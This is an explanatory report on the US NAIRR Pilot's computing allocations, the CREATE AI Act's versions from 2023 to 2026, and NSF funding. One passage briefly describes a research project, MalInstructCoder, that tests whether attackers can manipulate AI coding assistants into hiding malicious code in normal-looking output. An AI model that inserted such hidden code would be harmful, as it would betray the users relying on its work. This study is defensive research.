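# The NAIRR Pilot, the CREATE AI Act and US federal funding of public AI computing

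## What the NAIRR Pilot is and how it shares out computing

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a US programme of shared computing, data, AI models and training, meant for researchers and teachers outside the large technology companies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, has run a trial version, the NAIRR Pilot, since 24 January 2024. Researchers use the resources for free. Federal agencies supply some of them, and companies and nonprofits donate the rest.

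Most university researchers cannot afford the equipment that AI companies use. Training and running AI models takes compute, or processing capacity, mostly on specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs). The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) said that too often only well-resourced organisations had large amounts of compute and data, and that the divide was growing. An NSF brochure on the programme describes these resources as "increasingly out of reach for most colleges and universities". Swarthmore College's *NAIRR Pilot* (2026), a notice to staff at the small Pennsylvania college, lists memory, cooling and floor space as obstacles besides the price of chips, and says that far larger institutions cannot afford them either.

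The pilot shares out its resources through allocations, which are time-limited grants of computing time, cloud credit or model access to approved projects, usually without any cash. Computing time is often given in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. A company that gives computing time, credits, software or staff help instead of money makes an in-kind contribution. Congress can pass an authorization, a law that creates a programme like this or sets its rules, and an appropriation, a law that provides the money, normally for one fiscal year. A programme can have one without the other.

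### From task force to pilot

Bates, in *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, traces the idea for the NAIRR to a letter that urged the research community to seek a national AI infrastructure. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed the NSF to set up a task force in consultation with the White House science office. The task force's 12 members came equally from academia, government and private organisations. They started work in June 2021, held 11 public meetings and delivered their plan in January 2023.

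The NAIRR Task Force estimated that a full NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for resources in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years, so that new machines arrived as old ones aged. Each machine would be used for six years. An independent body would run the programme from day to day, at $55 million to $65 million a year, but would not operate all of the hardware itself. Outside evaluation would cost another $5 million a year. Congress would appropriate the resource money to several agencies, which would choose providers of computing and data through open competitions.

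The task force also described a smaller pilot that could start at once, in parallel with the full plan. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump has since revoked, gave the NSF 90 days to launch the pilot. The agency met the deadline. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* (2024) lists 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies as partners at the launch. The pilot was planned to last two years. According to Government Executive (2026), it was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming permanent under a new NAIRR Operations Center.

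The NSF did not have the $750 million for a funding round that the task force's 2023 plan called for, so it built the pilot from resources that agencies already ran and contributions from companies. Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* put the expected support over two years at tens of millions of dollars from federal agencies and a similar amount from the private sector. Even at the top of that range, the total is well below the amount planned for a single round.

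### Who supplies what

The main federal contribution is a group of publicly funded university supercomputers. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists 608 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips in the Vista system in Texas and 456 NVIDIA H100s in DeltaAI in Illinois. Smaller sets of H100s in San Diego, Pittsburgh and at Purdue University bring the total to 1,360 chips of that generation. Fewer are available to the pilot, because researchers also use some of these machines through ACCESS, the NSF's general programme for sharing out computing time. The Department of Energy provided its Summit supercomputer at the start and still offers a testbed of less common AI chips at Argonne National Laboratory. Other agencies give data, such as the Department of Agriculture's Census of Agriculture.

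The chipmaker NVIDIA made the largest pledge with a published dollar value at launch. Its *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot* puts the pledge at $30 million in technology over two years. Fierce Sensors reported that about $24 million of that was time on DGX Cloud, NVIDIA's rented AI supercomputing service. In *Broadening AI innovation* (2024), Microsoft promised $20 million in Azure cloud credits, along with access to OpenAI's models through Azure and work with Microsoft's own scientists. The cloud company Voltage Park joined later and gave one million hours on H100 chips, as the NSF announced in 2025. That equals about 114 chips running nonstop for a year. OpenAI and Anthropic supply access to their models directly.

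Published counts of the partners differ, partly because they come from different dates and partly because only some include the NSF. The launch list had 11 agencies, including the NSF. By late 2024, Bates counted the NSF and 12 others. In April 2025, *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) named 14 agencies, including the NSF, and 26 outside partners. The Voltage Park announcement gave 12 agencies and 27 partners, and in September 2025 the NSF gave 14 and 28. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, from spring 2026, gives 13 agencies besides the NSF and 28 private-sector contributors, which matches the September count.

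### An application from proposal to use

Anyone can access the open datasets and open models through the pilot's website without applying, but computing time and access to commercial models require a request. Requests must come through an eligible organisation physically located in the United States, although most resources do not require US citizenship. A 2024 version of the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists universities, nonprofits, government bodies, and startups and small businesses with federal grants among the eligible organisations. The project must have an AI component, and the team must publish its results openly.

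Applicants choose among four tracks:

| Track | What it is for | What the applicant sends |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up | Testing one resource for up to three months | A web form and an optional one-page document |
| Research | Most research projects, up to 12 months | A proposal of up to three pages |
| Classroom | University courses and short training | A three-page course description |
| Deep Partnership | Close work with one contributor | Similar to research, on that contributor's dates |

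A newcomer would normally begin with a start-up request, which reviewers decide within two weeks. This short trial matters because a full research proposal must use figures from earlier runs to show how much computing the project will need. In *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, a training session for applicants, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) rated one example excellent. The team in it knew from earlier work that one training run took about 500 hours on an NVIDIA A100, an older chip than the H100. It planned 200 runs, split between two machines, and asked for 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to keep six A100s busy for most of a year, plus 25,000 hours on Intel's AI chips.

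A weaker proposal asked for 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours, and cited past experiments that used 1,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours. Michael and Middelkoop criticized it for not showing how the requested total was calculated from those experiments. Projects can also request the use of models. For example, the operators of a public data portal with about a million users a month wanted a year of OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer queries, and put the cost at $16,000. The teaching example was a class of 150 students who needed 16,200 hours of ordinary notebook computing and 3,000 GPU-hours for a final project.

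The pilot reviews research proposals about once a month. At least two reviewers judge each proposal on its fit with the pilot's priorities, its method, the team's experience and readiness to start, the need for the resources and the estimate of how much the project will use. A committee with a representative from every resource provider, including companies, then matches successful proposals to machines or services. It may reduce the amount or move the project to a different system. Applicants get a decision within three months, and setup takes another one to three weeks. Successful applicants then have up to 12 months to use their allocation, up from six months in the first call in 2024, and must file progress reports.

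Requests have no fixed upper limit, and awards differ greatly in size. David Baker of the University of Washington received 5,000 hours on a computer in Texas to train protein models. UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025) advertised much larger awards of up to $3.5 million each in Azure credits, for up to three projects.

An allocation covers computing time, often a large cost of AI research, but researchers have to pay staff and students from existing funds. In April 2025, the supported researchers held grants from 11 federal agencies as well as from foundations. A scientist at a small college who has no grant can get computing time and still be unable to staff the project.

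### What researchers have used it for

The NAIRR Pilot's first call gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including work on testing models, on interpretability (the study of how a model reaches its outputs) and on ensuring that models obey safety guarantees. The first 35 projects received access in May 2024, and DOE's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) lists AI safety and deepfake detection among their subjects. The priorities have since widened, and the 2025 list includes automated laboratories, simulation, sensitive data, open-source tools and workforce training as well as interpretability, security and trust.

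In one security project, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built a system called MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal. The NSF reports that the team uncovered a new risk, in which attackers target the assistant itself rather than the software it writes. In interpretability research, Northeastern University's National Deep Inference Fabric uses the pilot's resources and the DeltaAI machine to let outside scientists examine and alter the internal computations of very large models. Few university groups could run models of that size on their own equipment, so shared computing makes the most difference for this kind of work.

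A start-up allocation was enough for KnotGym, a simulated environment from Cornell University in which AI models try to tie, untie or reshape knots in rope, working from images. The models did well on simple untying and worse as the knots became more complex. The Cornell team presented the work at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Feng Liu, who studies epilepsy at the Stevens Institute of Technology, told Government Technology that training a model took his group a few weeks on its own handful of GPUs and a few days on the pilot's (*2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation*). Southern Oregon University, which has few computing resources of its own, used a cloud system at Indiana University to teach undergraduates the basics of machine learning.

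### Growth and demand

The pilot has grown steadily, but its growth is hard to chart because the unit changes between announcements. In September 2026 the NSF counted over 800 research projects. Bruch (2026) counted about 900 research teams and educators that month in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, written for the San Diego Supercomputer Center.

| Date | Supported since launch | Source |
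|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | More than 150 resource awards | Bates |
| April 2025 | 350 approved projects | Antypas |
| September 2025 | Over 400 research teams | NSF |
| Late 2025 | Nearly 600 research projects | Government Technology |
| Spring 2026 | More than 600 research teams and 6,000 students | NSF |
| September 2026 | Over 800 research projects | NSF |
| September 2026 | About 900 research teams and educators | Bruch |

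The best figure on applications is from April 2025, when Katie Antypas, the NSF official responsible for the pilot's computing, reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects, an approval rate of a little under three in five. Of the other 250 or so requests, some were presumably still under review and some will have failed on quality, like the proposal whose sums did not add up, so they should not all be counted as unmet demand. The ratio also leaves out demand from researchers who never applied and from projects that received less than they asked for.

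Other evidence on scarcity is mixed. Sandra Gesing, who heads the US Research Software Engineers Association, told Government Technology that many researchers do not know which resource suits them, and the same article says a shortage of GPUs limits both beginners and experts. Yet Antypas said 80 per cent of partner resources were in use, which suggests that some donated capacity went unused while applicants waited for other kinds. Consistent with this, her lessons from the first year were that users wanted faster, more interactive access and secure systems for sensitive data. She also thought the largest projects might need several institutions to work together.

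All of these totals measure access. A project counts once it receives an allocation, even if it produces nothing. The totals also don't show what the same teams would have achieved without the pilot by renting cloud time or using a smaller model. The NSF picked the examples it publishes, and Liu's weeks-to-days comparison is one user's account. A fair test would compare successful applicants with similar ones who narrowly missed out. The task force set aside $5 million a year for outside evaluation of the full NAIRR, and Antypas called for both short-term and long-term assessment.

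### The argument over donated computing

A programme that depends on donations from technology companies may tie its users more closely to those companies. On launch day, Semafor's *Silicon Valley teams up with U.S. government* (2024) described the pledges as a sign of the industry's growing closeness to government. Azure credits buy only Azure services, and students who learn on one company's tools tend to keep using them. NVIDIA said it would use insights from researchers on its platform to improve its technology. Companies also sit on the committee that matches projects to resources, which is awkward for a team that wants to look for flaws in a contributor's model. Applicants who ask only for government resources can keep their proposals hidden from the companies, but this doesn't help a team that needs a company's own model.

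Donors also decide when their gifts end. By September 2025 the cloud offers from NVIDIA, Amazon and Google were "on pause", and they were still on pause in January 2026, when NVIDIA's two-year pledge ran out. NVIDIA's cloud service, DGX Cloud, had made up four-fifths of that pledge by value. The government had meanwhile spent money to make the gift usable. UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* describes an NSF award that pays the university's staff to help researchers work on DGX Cloud.

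The NSF answers that donations bring in things the government does not have. Antypas called the partnership model "VERY advantageous" and said it provides a much richer range of resources and expertise than public provision alone. She is plainly right about AI models. No federal agency owns GPT or Claude, so researchers who want to study them need access from OpenAI or Anthropic, regardless of who pays. Not all contributors are technology giants. OpenMined's *Two Years In* describes tools that the nonprofit is building with Indiana University to remove identifying details from medical text.

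The case is weaker for chips. Voltage Park's million hours are on H100s, the same generation that the NSF's own machines in Illinois and San Diego already offer, so the gift added more capacity than new capability. Agency resources also supported more projects than industry resources did at the end of March 2025, 266 against 172, with some projects using both. If the companies withdrew, most of the pilot's computing projects could probably continue with longer waits, but the projects built on commercial models would have to find money or stop.

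Companies would still have had a role under the task force's plan, since commercial clouds could have competed to be providers. They would have been contractors, working to terms and dates that the government had agreed and paid for. This arrangement depended on Congress creating and funding the programme.

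## The CREATE AI Act from 2023 to 2026

Members of Congress first introduced the CREATE AI Act, which would create a permanent NAIRR, in July 2023. The name is short for "Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence". The bill has sponsors from both parties and has cleared committee three times, but neither chamber has held a floor vote on it. The version that a House committee approved in June 2026 is shorter than the original and would require the government to do much less.

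### The bill's path through two Congresses

Eight lawmakers introduced the bill on 28 July 2023, six months after the NAIRR Task Force delivered its plan. The House members were Democrats Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer and Republicans Michael McCaul and Jay Obernolte (MeriTalk, 2023). The senators were Democrats Martin Heinrich and Cory Booker and Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds.

A year passed before any committee acted. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version on 31 July 2024, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page *US HB5077* (2023). The House Science Committee approved the House version by voice vote on 11 September 2024, according to The Lobby's *CREATE AI Act of 2023*. Bills that have not become law expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so both versions died in January 2025.

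Obernolte and Beyer reintroduced the House bill on 26 March 2025 as H.R. 2385. The four original senators introduced theirs, S. 4441, more than a year later, on 29 April 2026. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 2385 by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. By then the bill had 35 sponsors, 26 Democrats and 9 Republicans, according to LegiScan's *US HB2385*.

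### How the original bill would run the NAIRR

Eshoo's draft of the *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, dated 19 July 2023, gave the NSF one year from enactment to establish the NAIRR and divided control among three bodies (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023). A steering subcommittee of federal agencies, chaired by the director of the White House science office, would approve the operating plan, request the budget and measure the programme's performance every year. A new NSF office with at least three full-time staff would oversee daily work. That office would hold an open competition to choose a nongovernmental organisation to run the NAIRR, and could replace the organisation after a poor yearly review.

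The operator would train newcomers, hire specialists in computing, privacy and ethics, and maintain the website where users access the resources. Committees with members from government, companies, universities and public interest groups would advise the operator and the NSF office.

The NAIRR would have to offer four kinds of resource, as far as appropriations allowed:

- computing, both on public machines and from commercial clouds, with structured access to AI models
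- data, including curated datasets and a shared store for data, code and models
- training materials and user support
- testbeds, where researchers can measure and compare AI systems.

Researchers, teachers and students could use the resources if they belonged to much the same kinds of US organisation as the pilot admits, including small businesses with federal funding. The draft excluded anyone working for the governments of certain countries, including China and Russia. The operator could charge fees, but any fee schedule had to include a free tier and let users buy more at cost.

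A clause particularly important for safety research required the operator to give "a significant percentage" of each year's computing to projects mainly about privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety, security or the trustworthiness of AI. Those projects would get priority if demand exceeded supply.

### Three House texts and a Senate one

The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) kept this structure but changed much of the wording. It cut the words "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" from the programme's first purpose and replaced outreach to groups underrepresented in science with general outreach. It also removed civil rights from the topics given priority for computing, but kept safety, ethics and privacy.

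The main addition was a one-sentence section on funding that authorized the NAIRR to accept "donations of cash, services, and personal property from the private sector", where personal property means movable goods such as equipment. The section permits donations "to the maximum extent practicable" but does not rule out appropriations, although MeriTalk (2025) reported that it meant the NAIRR would run on donations instead of new federal money. The 2023 draft had already provided for in-kind contributions, so the section's main change was to allow cash.

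In June 2026 Obernolte offered a substitute that replaced the whole bill. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), the NSF would have to create the NAIRR only if the agency's director "determines the NAIRR pilot program" to be successful. The text does not define success or set a deadline for deciding, so a director who disliked the programme could block it by never making a finding. The committee's record of the meeting describes the substitute as making "conforming and technical changes", but this looks like a stock phrase, since the committee used it for almost every substitute it adopted that day.

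The substitute also drops the White House-chaired subcommittee and the NSF programme office, and lets the director decide whether to use an outside operator. Instead of an independent assessment, the operator would publish its own annual review, which is a weak check on an organisation that wants its contract renewed. The substitute removes the clause on cash donations and restores civil rights to the list of concerns the NSF must consider when it reviews resources. Members added one amendment, from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, to ensure that the NAIRR's resources work together.

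The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) requires the NSF to establish the NAIRR within a year, regardless of how the director judges the pilot, and puts a programme office inside the part of the NSF that already manages advanced computing.

| | House bill, 2023 | House bill, 2025 | House substitute, June 2026 | Senate bill, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the NSF create the NAIRR? | Yes, within a year | Yes, within a year | Only if its director finds the pilot successful | Yes, within a year |
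| White House-chaired subcommittee | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| NSF programme office | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside operator | Required | Required | Optional | Optional, and can be several |
| Share of computing for safety and ethics | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outside scrutiny | Independent assessment | Independent assessment | None required | Advisory committee |
| Private donations | In kind | In kind and cash | In kind | In kind |
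| Free tier if the NAIRR charges fees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sum authorized | None | None | None | None |

The two 2026 texts also treat foreign ties differently. The Senate bill excludes individuals who work for listed foreign governments, as the earlier House bills did. The House substitute bars any organisation that operates in a "foreign country of concern", a group that includes China. Read literally, this wording could exclude an American university for having a campus in China.

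None of the four texts authorizes a sum of money, so they give the appropriations committees no figure to work from. At the same meeting, the House Science Committee did approve a specific amount, $20 million a year, for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office. Obernolte proposed raising that to $100 million but withdrew the proposal.

### The case for a permanent resource

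Supporters talk most about access. Obernolte told the committee that, as the computing needed for advanced AI grows, research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". Booker similarly said that cost had pushed too many researchers to the sidelines (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans*, 2026). Demand for the pilot makes this the best-supported of the arguments, but the pilot already provides that access without a law. The Act could make the access permanent, though the House substitute makes even that depend on the director.

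Safety groups want researchers outside AI companies to be able to check what the companies build. Daniel Colson, who runs the advocacy group AI Policy Network, said the Senate bill would support new ways of testing AI and the alignment research needed to prevent a loss of control over very capable systems. He called independent evaluation of models "a national security and public safety imperative". The Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, backed the 2023 bill.

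The 2023 text supports Colson's argument better than S. 4441, the bill he endorsed. Young's office announced that S. 4441 would "focus on improving the safety, reliability, and trustworthiness of AI", but the bill contains no such provision. The Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access* lists testing and evaluating AI systems among the programme's four main goals. That goal appears in the 2023 and 2025 House texts but not in S. 4441. Alignment researchers would compete for computing on the same terms as everyone else, unless the NSF chose to favour them, as it did in the pilot's first call. No version of the bill requires AI companies to let outsiders study their models.

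Young argued that the United States "cannot cede leadership in AI development to China" and that wider access would help American researchers make advances. Rounds, also a Republican, presented the bill as a way to meet goals in President Trump's AI Action Plan. Presenting the bill this way probably helps win Republican votes. It is harder to assess whether the bill would make the United States more competitive, because public computing might affect competitiveness mostly through the people it trains, many years later.

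Industry has supported the bill from the start. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists OpenAI, Google and IBM among its endorsers, and several technology trade associations backed the 2026 versions. These companies would gain trained workers, and some would gain customers.

### Objections and replies

The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university computing departments and industrial laboratories, warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that if Congress created the programme without funding it, the NSF would have to take the money from its other work. The bill's sponsors had promised to avoid "a massive new federal expenditure" by drawing on partners' contributions. CRA replied that donations were unlikely to make up for missing federal money, and asked whether it was prudent to maintain the programme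 without federal funding. CRA attributed the bill's lack of an authorized sum to the budget climate of 2025, but Eshoo's earlier draft had no sum either.

*CREATE AI Act of 2023*, a paper from the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, raised a different concern, that two agencies would have overlapping responsibilities for funding and oversight. It also questioned possible requirements on diversity, equity and inclusion. Later drafts largely addressed both concerns. The 2025 bill dropped most of the language on underrepresented groups, and both 2026 bills put the NSF in sole charge. This last change also removed the subcommittee's yearly evaluation, which would have given someone outside the NSF a reason to look at results.

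A publicly funded NAIRR could also become a subsidy to cloud companies. The 2023 and 2025 bills required it to include public cloud providers, so part of any appropriation would have gone to firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In return, the government would have gotten capacity quickly. The 2026 bills no longer mention clouds and refer only to "computational resources". This weakens the objection, but the NSF could still buy cloud time.

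Duplication is also a reasonable concern, because the NSF already shares university supercomputers through its ACCESS programme. The Senate bill addresses this by having the NAIRR connect researchers to resources that agencies, states and others provide, and by placing it under the NSF office that now handles advanced computing. This avoids most duplication, but it adds very little computing unless Congress or the agencies pay for more machines.

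No version of the NAIRR that Congress has considered would let universities train models to rival the largest commercial ones. The sponsors' fact sheet, *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, contrasted academic needs with the spending of companies such as Google and Meta, which it put at tens of billions of dollars a year. The task force's $2.6 billion plan works out at about $430 million a year, or roughly 2 per cent of a $20 billion annual investment.

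Much academic work, including the pilot's interpretability and security projects, does not need computing on that scale. For such projects, it is more useful to compare the pilot's resources with what a university can afford by itself. The objection about scale weakens the argument about China more, at least where that argument is about building the most capable models.

### Why it has not passed

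In 2025, Obernolte was "really optimistic" that the CREATE AI Act would become law. Nobody voted against it in the House committee in 2026. At the same meeting, a bill on teaching schoolchildren about AI and another on measuring data centres' energy use each received one no vote.

However, broad support does not guarantee a bill a floor vote. House leaders decide which bills get floor time, and a single senator can block the quick procedure for uncontroversial bills. CRA judged in 2025 that the CREATE AI Act would need to join a broader package to advance. The House Science Committee held the bill for 15 months before voting, and MeriTalk noted in spring 2026 that the Senate version had arrived just before a busy election season. The pilot's survival has probably also reduced the urgency, because lawmakers who like the NAIRR can see it working and the new NAIRR Operations Center is due to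 continue it.

In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of a package, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Section 423 would establish the NAIRR within a year and is much closer to the 2025 bill than to the substitute that Obernolte offered three weeks later. It keeps the steering subcommittee, the NSF programme office, the outside operator and the independent assessment. It reserves a significant share of computing for projects on safety, security or other subjects in the public interest. Private companies less than seven years old with fewer than 500 employees could use the NAIRR, even without federal funding, and the programme could not rely on a single cloud provider.

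The draft tied the NAIRR to the much more contested issue of state AI regulation. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the draft would override many state laws on AI for three years. The draft would also set rules for the developers of the most advanced models. A member of Congress who wanted the NAIRR would have to accept the draft's position on state regulation. Large bills also have to satisfy more committees. The House sent H.R. 8516, an April 2026 bill that LegiScan lists as related to the CREATE AI Act, to seven committees.

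By July the package was breaking up. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a separate bill that took up its provisions on audits and transparency for advanced AI developers. In mid-September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. The House voted that week on a bill to protect residents from the costs of data centres, which suggests that AI measures could reach the floor when they dealt with costs that voters were paying.

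LegiScan's record at the start of September 2026 showed no action on H.R. 2385 after the June committee vote, and there was no known floor vote in either chamber by early December. Congress could also put the NAIRR in the annual defence bill, as it did with the National AI Initiative Act in 2020, but it is unclear whether this year's bill will include it.

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the CREATE AI Act has not become law by then, both versions will expire, and supporters will have to introduce new bills and take them through committee again. They will also have to choose between requiring the NSF to create a NAIRR and letting its director decline to do so. The existing programme would not close, because the NSF has always run it without such a law and pays its share from annual appropriations.

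## What Congress has paid for

The NSF pays for the NAIRR Pilot out of its general research account, which held about $7.18 billion in FY2026. The pilot's share that year was $30 million, an amount given in a statement that accompanied the spending law. The NAIRR has therefore been able to receive money without a law of its own.

### How the money reaches the pilot

Congress funds the NSF through six accounts. Directions about individual programmes usually appear in the reports and statements that accompany the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The House and Senate appropriations committees each write a bill and a report, and negotiators then agree on a final law and an explanatory statement.

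For FY2026, the House committee proposed $25 million for the pilot and the Senate committee proposed $30 million, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) and *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). The final agreement used the Senate figure, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget-tracking service.

An amount in an explanatory statement has less legal force than one in the law itself. Section 4 of the FY2026 act, printed in the Congressional Record's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), gives the explanatory statement the same effect as one from a conference committee, which traditionally settles differences between the House and Senate. Those statements guide agencies but are not law. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held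 that when Congress provides a lump sum, directions in committee reports do not legally bind the agency.

Congress can make the amounts binding by referring to them in the act, as it did in FY2026 for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which must spend the amounts specified in the statement's tables. Section 4 alone does not do this for the NAIRR. Agencies still have good reason to comply, because the same committees write their budgets every year and expect notice before an agency moves money away from a programme. The $30 million is therefore fairly safe while the NSF wants to run the pilot, but it would do little to stop an administration that wanted to end the pilot.

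### Requests and results since FY2024

The table shows the pilot's funding alongside the NSF's total at each stage. A dash means the budget documents and summaries cited here list no separate amount for the NAIRR.

| Fiscal year and stage | NAIRR | NSF total |
|---|---|---|
| FY2024, final | – | $9.06 billion |
| FY2025, president's request | $30 million | $10.18 billion |
| FY2025, final | – | $9.06 billion |
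| FY2026, president's request | – | $3.90 billion |
| FY2026, House committee | $25 million | $7.00 billion |
| FY2026, Senate committee | $30 million | $9.00 billion |
| FY2026, final | $30 million | $8.75 billion |
| FY2027, president's request | – | $3.96 billion |
| FY2027, House committee | – | $7.00 billion |
| FY2027, Senate draft | – | $8.8 billion |
| FY2027, final | Not yet passed | Not yet passed |

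President Biden asked for $30 million for the pilot in his FY2025 budget. Congress did not pass a regular NSF spending bill for that year. In March 2025 it continued the previous year's account totals without setting new amounts for individual programmes.

The pilot's FY2026 funding depended little on the larger dispute over the NSF's budget. The House committee proposed $2 billion less for the agency than the Senate committee did, but the two differed by only $5 million on the pilot. Both set aside about a third of one per cent of their NSF total for it. In *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, a notice from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the $30 million as new money for shared research infrastructure.

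The House Appropriations Committee approved its FY2027 bill on 13 May 2026. *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026), by COSSA, an association that lobbies for social science research, says the committee's report praises the NSF's investments in AI and directs the agency to prioritise AI and quantum computing. But the bill would cut the NSF's funding by 20 per cent. The Senate Appropriations Committee published a draft on 12 November. A summary by the committee's Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives the NSF's funding as $8.8 billion, barely above its FY2026 level, and lists AI among the fields the money should support.

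With neither bill finished, Congress passed a stopgap law, which President Trump signed on 2 September. It funds agencies at FY2026 rates until 11 December and bars most new programmes, according to Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026). If the NSF spreads the pilot's $30 million evenly over the year, the pilot would have about $6 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December. It can continue, but any large expansion would probably have to wait for a full-year law. Negotiations were still under way in the session after the November elections, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

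### Backing the NAIRR while cutting the NSF

The Trump administration has asked Congress to support the NAIRR and to cut the budget of the agency that runs it by more than half. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), the National Science Foundation promises to move the NAIRR "beyond the pilot stage" so that it can support research and train people to use AI. The AI section gives no cost for this. The foundation requests $655 million for AI in total, down from $965 million in FY2025.

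That is 32 per cent less for AI than in FY2026, while the NSF as a whole would be cut by nearly 55 per cent. AI's share of the NSF budget would rise from 11 per cent to about 17. However, the NSF warns that its AI total may overlap with other topics. A project on AI for drug discovery, for example, might count towards both AI and biotechnology.

Because of the overlap, a budget request can maintain "AI" spending on paper while cutting funding for the people who work on it. In its FY2026 request, the administration proposed slightly more for AI than the NSF had spent in FY2024. The Congressional Research Service reported that the same request would have cut the directorate for computer science by 65 per cent, from $989 million to $346 million.

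The administration argues that money is tight and that the National Science Foundation (NSF) should concentrate on the fields that matter most to the country's economy and security. The NSF says it has reviewed its whole portfolio to make sure public investments "translate into strategic advantage". It also wants private partners to carry more of the cost. Its main example is a group of nine regional technology programmes, which received an initial $135 million from the NSF and then more than $1.5 billion in matching commitments from companies, nonprofits, and state and local governments.

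This example is encouraging, but committed money may not be spent, and regional technology programmes offer local businesses and governments a fairly direct return. Companies have less reason to pay for a university group that wants to test their models or study a question with no product in view. According to the request, fundamental research helps to stop AI from being "driven solely by near-term market forces". The request promises to support work on interpretability and on controlling AI systems, both of which safety researchers have used the pilot to study.

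Critics reply that the NSF can't build up one part of American science while letting the rest decline. The Coalition for National Science Funding, which represents universities and scientific societies, asked House appropriators for $9.9 billion for the NSF. Its letter, reported by the American Institute of Physics, lists the "nascent" NAIRR alongside telescopes and physics laboratories as infrastructure that the agency must maintain. The coalition's members receive much of this money, so they have a financial interest in a larger budget.

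Their argument is strong in the NAIRR's case because its users depend on separate grants to pay their students and staff. The FY2027 request would cut the NSF's combined research and education budget from $8.1 billion to $3.4 billion. Even if the NAIRR grew under that budget, many of the groups it was built for would have fewer people to run experiments. Small colleges would probably suffer most, since they have little other research money.

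Congress has so far sided with the critics on the NSF's total budget. A Senate Appropriations Committee summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, calls the president's proposed cuts "draconian" and says that the final law rejects them. The NSF received $8.75 billion for FY2026, more than twice the request but $310 million less than in FY2025. Widder (2026), in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, argues that the agency's standing in the executive branch has collapsed while the appropriations committees "never stopped defending it". But the House committee has twice proposed giving the NSF only $7 billion, which suggests that its support has limits.

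The White House has not changed its position much either. Its FY2027 request for the NSF is within 2 per cent of the one Congress turned down. At a House hearing in July 2026, lawmakers questioned Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about research cuts, and he said overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

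### What $30 million buys

Suppose that the NSF spent the pilot's entire FY2026 amount on renting GPUs at $2.50 an hour. This is an illustrative price, since real ones vary with the chip and the length of the contract. The calculation is:

- $30 million ÷ $2.50 = 12 million GPU-hours
- 12 million GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 1,370 GPUs running nonstop.

This happens to be almost the same as the number of recent NVIDIA chips, 1,360, in the university supercomputers that the pilot uses. It would be enough for 240 projects the size of the one that asked for 50,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA chips. At $5 an hour, the money would buy half as much computing time.

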